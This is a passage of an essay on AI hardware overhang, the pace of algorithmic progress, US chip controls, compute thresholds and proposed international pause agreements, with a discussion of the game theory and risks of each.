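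That is reassuring only for about the first year of an intelligence explosion, because over five years 3-fold annual gains multiply to 243-fold and 2.5-fold gains to about 98-fold. The correction also assumes that researchers would have found the 2026 methods without the larger computer.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which AI companies normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoped that companies would use this measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that really came next, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5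 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next word or fragment.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses loss figures for 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

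The published chart doesn't show how much of this was due to software, because it plots loss against date, not against training compute as Raschka would have liked. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and an algorithm that is ten times as efficient has the same effect.

One fairly mundane explanation involves both software and hardware. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used its accumulated compute in a few increasingly large runs. gw doesn't insist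 that this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, and the factor of seven partly reflects how badly the earlier period went.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress in the early years and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test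 sample is small.

Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining, when reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems. Kaplan, who is behind the 2020 rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own curve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier.

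The two kinds of measure have accelerated at different times. Ability began to rise about twice as fast in April 2024 by the Rosetta Stone method, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026 the loss broke from its trend, but neither METR's index of ability nor Epoch AI's, which uses the Rosetta Stone method, shows a matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, which would let test scores rise without much change in loss. Using long answers better is progress in software, but it also depends on hardware, because long answers take more compute to produce.

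So the sevenfold figure is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but poor evidence of how fast software improved. If OpenAI published the training compute of the same 13 models, anyone could make a first estimate of the split between software and hardware.

### Busy chips can still be an overhang

gw's account describes a small hardware overhang inside one company: the computing power was there, something in the software prevented its use, and improvement was quick once the obstacle had gone. It would be a mistake to picture rows of idle machines. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues note, and companies do not keep buying at that rate if they have nothing for the chips to do. In that sense hardware is scarce.

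Sandberg's argument works even if no hardware is idle, as long as somebody can redirect it. Suppose a company uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions, then trains an AI that can do research. If each copy needs eight chips, moving half of the customer chips to research would give the company 3,750 AI researchers, within days if the software is ready. Using this overhang would cost the company the revenue from those chips, whereas using idle hardware would not. A company that expected the research to put it far ahead of its rivals would probably accept that loss.

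Hardware scarcity rules out, at least for now, the 2010 scenario in which hardware becomes cheap and plentiful while researchers wait for an idea. Developers have been using more compute as fast as they could get it, and finding the ideas along the way. That is closer to the hardware-limited case, except that training a model takes far more compute than running a copy, so the chips used for training can then run thousands of copies.

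### What US chip controls can show

Restrictions on China's access to advanced chips are the closest thing to an experiment on whether software or hardware limits AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

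If so, hardware is a real limit for Moonshot. Yet the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones, despite the restrictions already in place. Whether that gap is small depends on how fast software improves. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms can match today's leading model once algorithms are ten times as efficient, which takes about 25 months at 3-fold annual progress, 15 months at 6-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. A lag of some months could therefore mean that software progress is very fast, or just that Chinese companies had more compute than the restrictions were meant to allow, partly through those overseas data centres.

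It could also mean that they borrowed some of the software. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. In that case, the lag shows how quickly a follower can catch up with a developer that has more chips, not how fast either would progress if nobody had those chips. Moonshot's forecast has a similar weakness, because the same article describes a crackdown on distillation. If a company loses access to chips and to American models' answers at the same time, it will be hard to tell which loss slowed it down.

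## How much can limits on hardware achieve?

Sandberg ended *Why early singularities are softer* with a few policy ideas for a world in which AI is software-limited, but had doubts about nearly all of them. The first was to build institutions ready for a late breakthrough. This might involve researchers who recognise the danger, incentives to limit arms races and the spread of the technology, and perhaps a deliberate slowing of Moore's law. Sandberg expected this to be very hard, because few people would pay to maintain defences for years against something that seemed unlikely, and asked "who would want to slow down Moore's law?"

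Another idea was to find the missing software sooner, while hardware was still scarce, but if that were easy, somebody would presumably have done it already. The last idea was to develop whole brain emulation first, by working harder on brain scanning and the relevant neuroscience. Emulation might also reveal enough about cognition to make AI arrive sooner. Sandberg thought this would be a fairly good outcome, since there wouldn't yet be much spare hardware.

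In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman had already considered the claim that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI, and how AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. By 2026 several groups had published detailed plans for restraint, so a breakthrough would at least not surprise everyone. The question about Moore's law is harder to answer than it was in 2010, because companies now want every AI chip they can get.

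### Three kinds of limit

Slowing Moore's law would limit how much hardware exists. Governments can also limit what people use hardware for, or limit the research that makes it more productive.

In the earlier example, a budget could run 1,024 copies of an AI whose software arrived 20 years after the hardware. If governments had stopped hardware progress after ten years, the same budget would run only 32 copies. The takeoff would be less abrupt, but if a missing idea caused the delay, AI would still arrive in the same year. In practice it would probably arrive somewhat later, because researchers also need hardware to find the idea.

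A cap on use might forbid very large training runs but let companies buy unlimited chips for other work. This delays AI for as long as large training runs are the only way to build it. Meanwhile the stock of chips grows, and if the cap ends, companies can quickly switch those chips to training or to running AI systems that do research.

Only a limit on research acts directly on software. It could delay a breakthrough even if the hardware for it already exists. But if hardware keeps improving in the meantime, the result is the late, sharp takeoff that Shulman and Sandberg warned about. A government that wants both a delay and a gradual takeoff therefore has to limit both hardware and research.

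### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A training compute threshold is a legal or treaty limit on how much compute can be used to train one model. Regulators can measure compute before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. But the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve.

Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted compute. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the model will need only the permitted amount after ln 100 / ln *g* years.

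| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the model fits under the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

The first and last rows are the ends of the range Barnett cites. Setting the threshold ten times lower adds about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

All these rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from methods that help much more in large runs than in small ones, so progress under a threshold might be slower. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found for small models, the example would take about seven years. But those models used 10^19 operations, far below any threshold under discussion, so the real time would probably be shorter.

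Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would forbid more training that is harmless and require governments to oversee a larger number of smaller groups of chips. Barnett points out that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He also calls algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but the spread of chips only difficult to reverse. To restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would therefore probably need some limits on research.

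A few months is much shorter than the times in the table, but a model that needs only four times the permitted compute fits under the threshold after 15 months if progress is 3-fold per year, and after four months if it is 60-fold. The proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has about this much margin over some existing models. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Barnett is a co-author, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

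Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips and track new ones. People could keep using existing AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Even if better methods cut the computation needed only threefold each year, developers could by now train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^24 operations.

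Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. If algorithms improved 3-fold each year, the compute needed for any given ability would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and no fixed threshold could remain effective. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

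Limits on research are easier to enforce while few people can advance the frontier, which Barnett says is still the case. They would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research, and a training threshold does not stop anyone from running such a system after it exists. Barnett therefore recommends acting early.

### What builds up during a pause

If countries stop developing more capable AI but keep buying chips, the overhang grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects an agreement between two rival countries. Its figures are scenario numbers, not estimates, and several come from judgments by the AI Futures Project.

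Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so each country has 16 times as much after a 24-month pause. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it quadruples.

One country starts six months behind the other. If only the leader paused, the follower would take 12 months to catch up rather than six, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. If both pause and the follower breaks the agreement after a year, it needs 8.61 months to catch up. After two years it needs only 5.74 months, although neither country's AI has improved during the pause. The time falls by only about half because learning from the leader does not depend on the follower's compute. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the two-year pause would reduce its time from 6 months to 1.71.

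A shorter catch-up time makes the agreement harder to sustain, because the leader has less time to discover a violation and respond. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for breaking the agreement without a timely response, and 1.0 for an open race. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, breaking the agreement stops paying when

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be at least about 32%. The less time there is, the more monitoring the countries need to reach that figure. When the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, the monitoring costs each country more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That happens after 18.9 months, the last date at which the model can support cooperation.

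The date depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, and rises to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never supportable. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values the countries place on survival and control, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the date. If the chip stock did not grow during the pause, the catch-up time would not shrink.

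Gan also points out that a follower that overtakes the paused leader may not win. In the scenario, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if a temporary lead has value in itself.

### The objection to Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by holding back algorithmic progress while compute continues to grow. AI still improves during this time, mostly because it has more hardware.

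Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this would make a collapse of the deal very dangerous. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 5², or 25, times as fast as it would have been without the extra compute, and if it failed in 2040, 5⁴, or roughly 600, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because companies could study methods that the agreement forbids them to use.

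The figure of 600 is probably too high. Under the square-root rule, the speedups would be 10-fold and 100-fold, and an explosion that depends on week-long experiments cannot finish in a day. But even a 10-fold speedup would reduce a year to about five weeks.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra compute could do great harm.

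The plan's answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular authorisation from the other to keep working. If either side started racing, the other would destroy that side's data centres and stop authorising its chips, which would remove most of the overhang.

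Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a violation, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild, so both countries might lose most of their physical economy. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval, but that would require trusting AI with the decision to bomb another country's property.

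Some readers of Plan A had the opposite concern. In the online discussion of its release, one critic complained that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a far more efficient algorithm, and proposed penalties for sharing new results. Another participant replied that the plan does include significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Both concerns can be valid, since a much better algorithm would be most dangerous when there was plenty of hardware to run it on.

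### Why a pause may still help

A pause that creates an overhang can still lower the total risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and at first assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Gan attributes part of the risk to the time spent at each level of AI capability and part to each increase in capability. The monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

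A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to *H*, because the first AI is not very dangerous. Compute quadruples during the pause, so development then moves faster through the levels at which waiting is most dangerous, which subtracts 0.201 from *H*. Together, these effects lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the AI that exists by then is so dangerous that waiting adds more to *H* than the faster development later removes.

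In this model, the early pause helps because of the overhang. This result assumes that a given step in ability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. Sandberg thought a fast takeoff was more dangerous, and Gan accepts that if fast steps are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

The case for pausing is much stronger if safety research works. If it is as productive as Gan estimates from the AI Futures Project's judgments, moving research compute to safety during the same early pause cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15%. This version also assumes that the company resumes at its original pace and uses the spare compute to serve customers. The 15% is not a forecast, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

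The history of other technologies gives a different reason to doubt that a pause leads to a sudden jump. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, interrupted progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

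The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War began, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. But few people were spending much money on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

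Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked, and may be slow to return. Demand for the input may also fall, which matters because AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses. This last reason applies to a pause that stops people buying chips, but barely applies to Plan A, in which they keep building data centres.

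The study is weaker evidence against the original 2010 argument, which concerned delays caused by missing ideas. Heninger excluded such delays from the study, though he found good examples of them. Optical cables, for instance, stalled until engineers could make three changes work together, then improved rapidly and returned to the earlier trend. Cables and cars also can't design their successors, so we can learn little from their history about an intelligence explosion. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

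### Fewer chips, or different uses for them

Forethought's alternative to Plan A would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This would leave less spare compute if the agreement collapsed. But gains from software may be less safe than gains from hardware. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas a more efficient design might reason in a form people cannot read. New algorithms also spread more easily than chips.

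Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting hardware first, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres that people already depend on.

A commenter in the Plan A discussion guessed that heavily restricting the supply of compute could, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithmic research continued. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 14 million times as efficient after 15 years. The guess is therefore plausible only if scarce hardware also greatly slows software progress, or if superintelligence needs far more compute than companies have now.

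Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder measure that does not restrict the chip stock. AI companies would publish how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

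The cap covers experiments on algorithms and data as well as the training of new models. It can't stop people from having ideas, but it slows software progress in a way that a threshold for single training runs does not.

A simple calculation gives about the same delay. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Reducing that share to 15% cuts the compute for this research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, capabilities research regains its original amount of compute in just under 13 months.

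By then, however, the company has more than four times as many chips and uses most of them for other work. If the cap ended, it could raise capabilities research from 15% of its compute back to 64%, giving that research 4.3 times as much compute almost at once. Under the square-root rule, the research would then go about twice as fast. Larsen and Dean think the year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable agreement in place.
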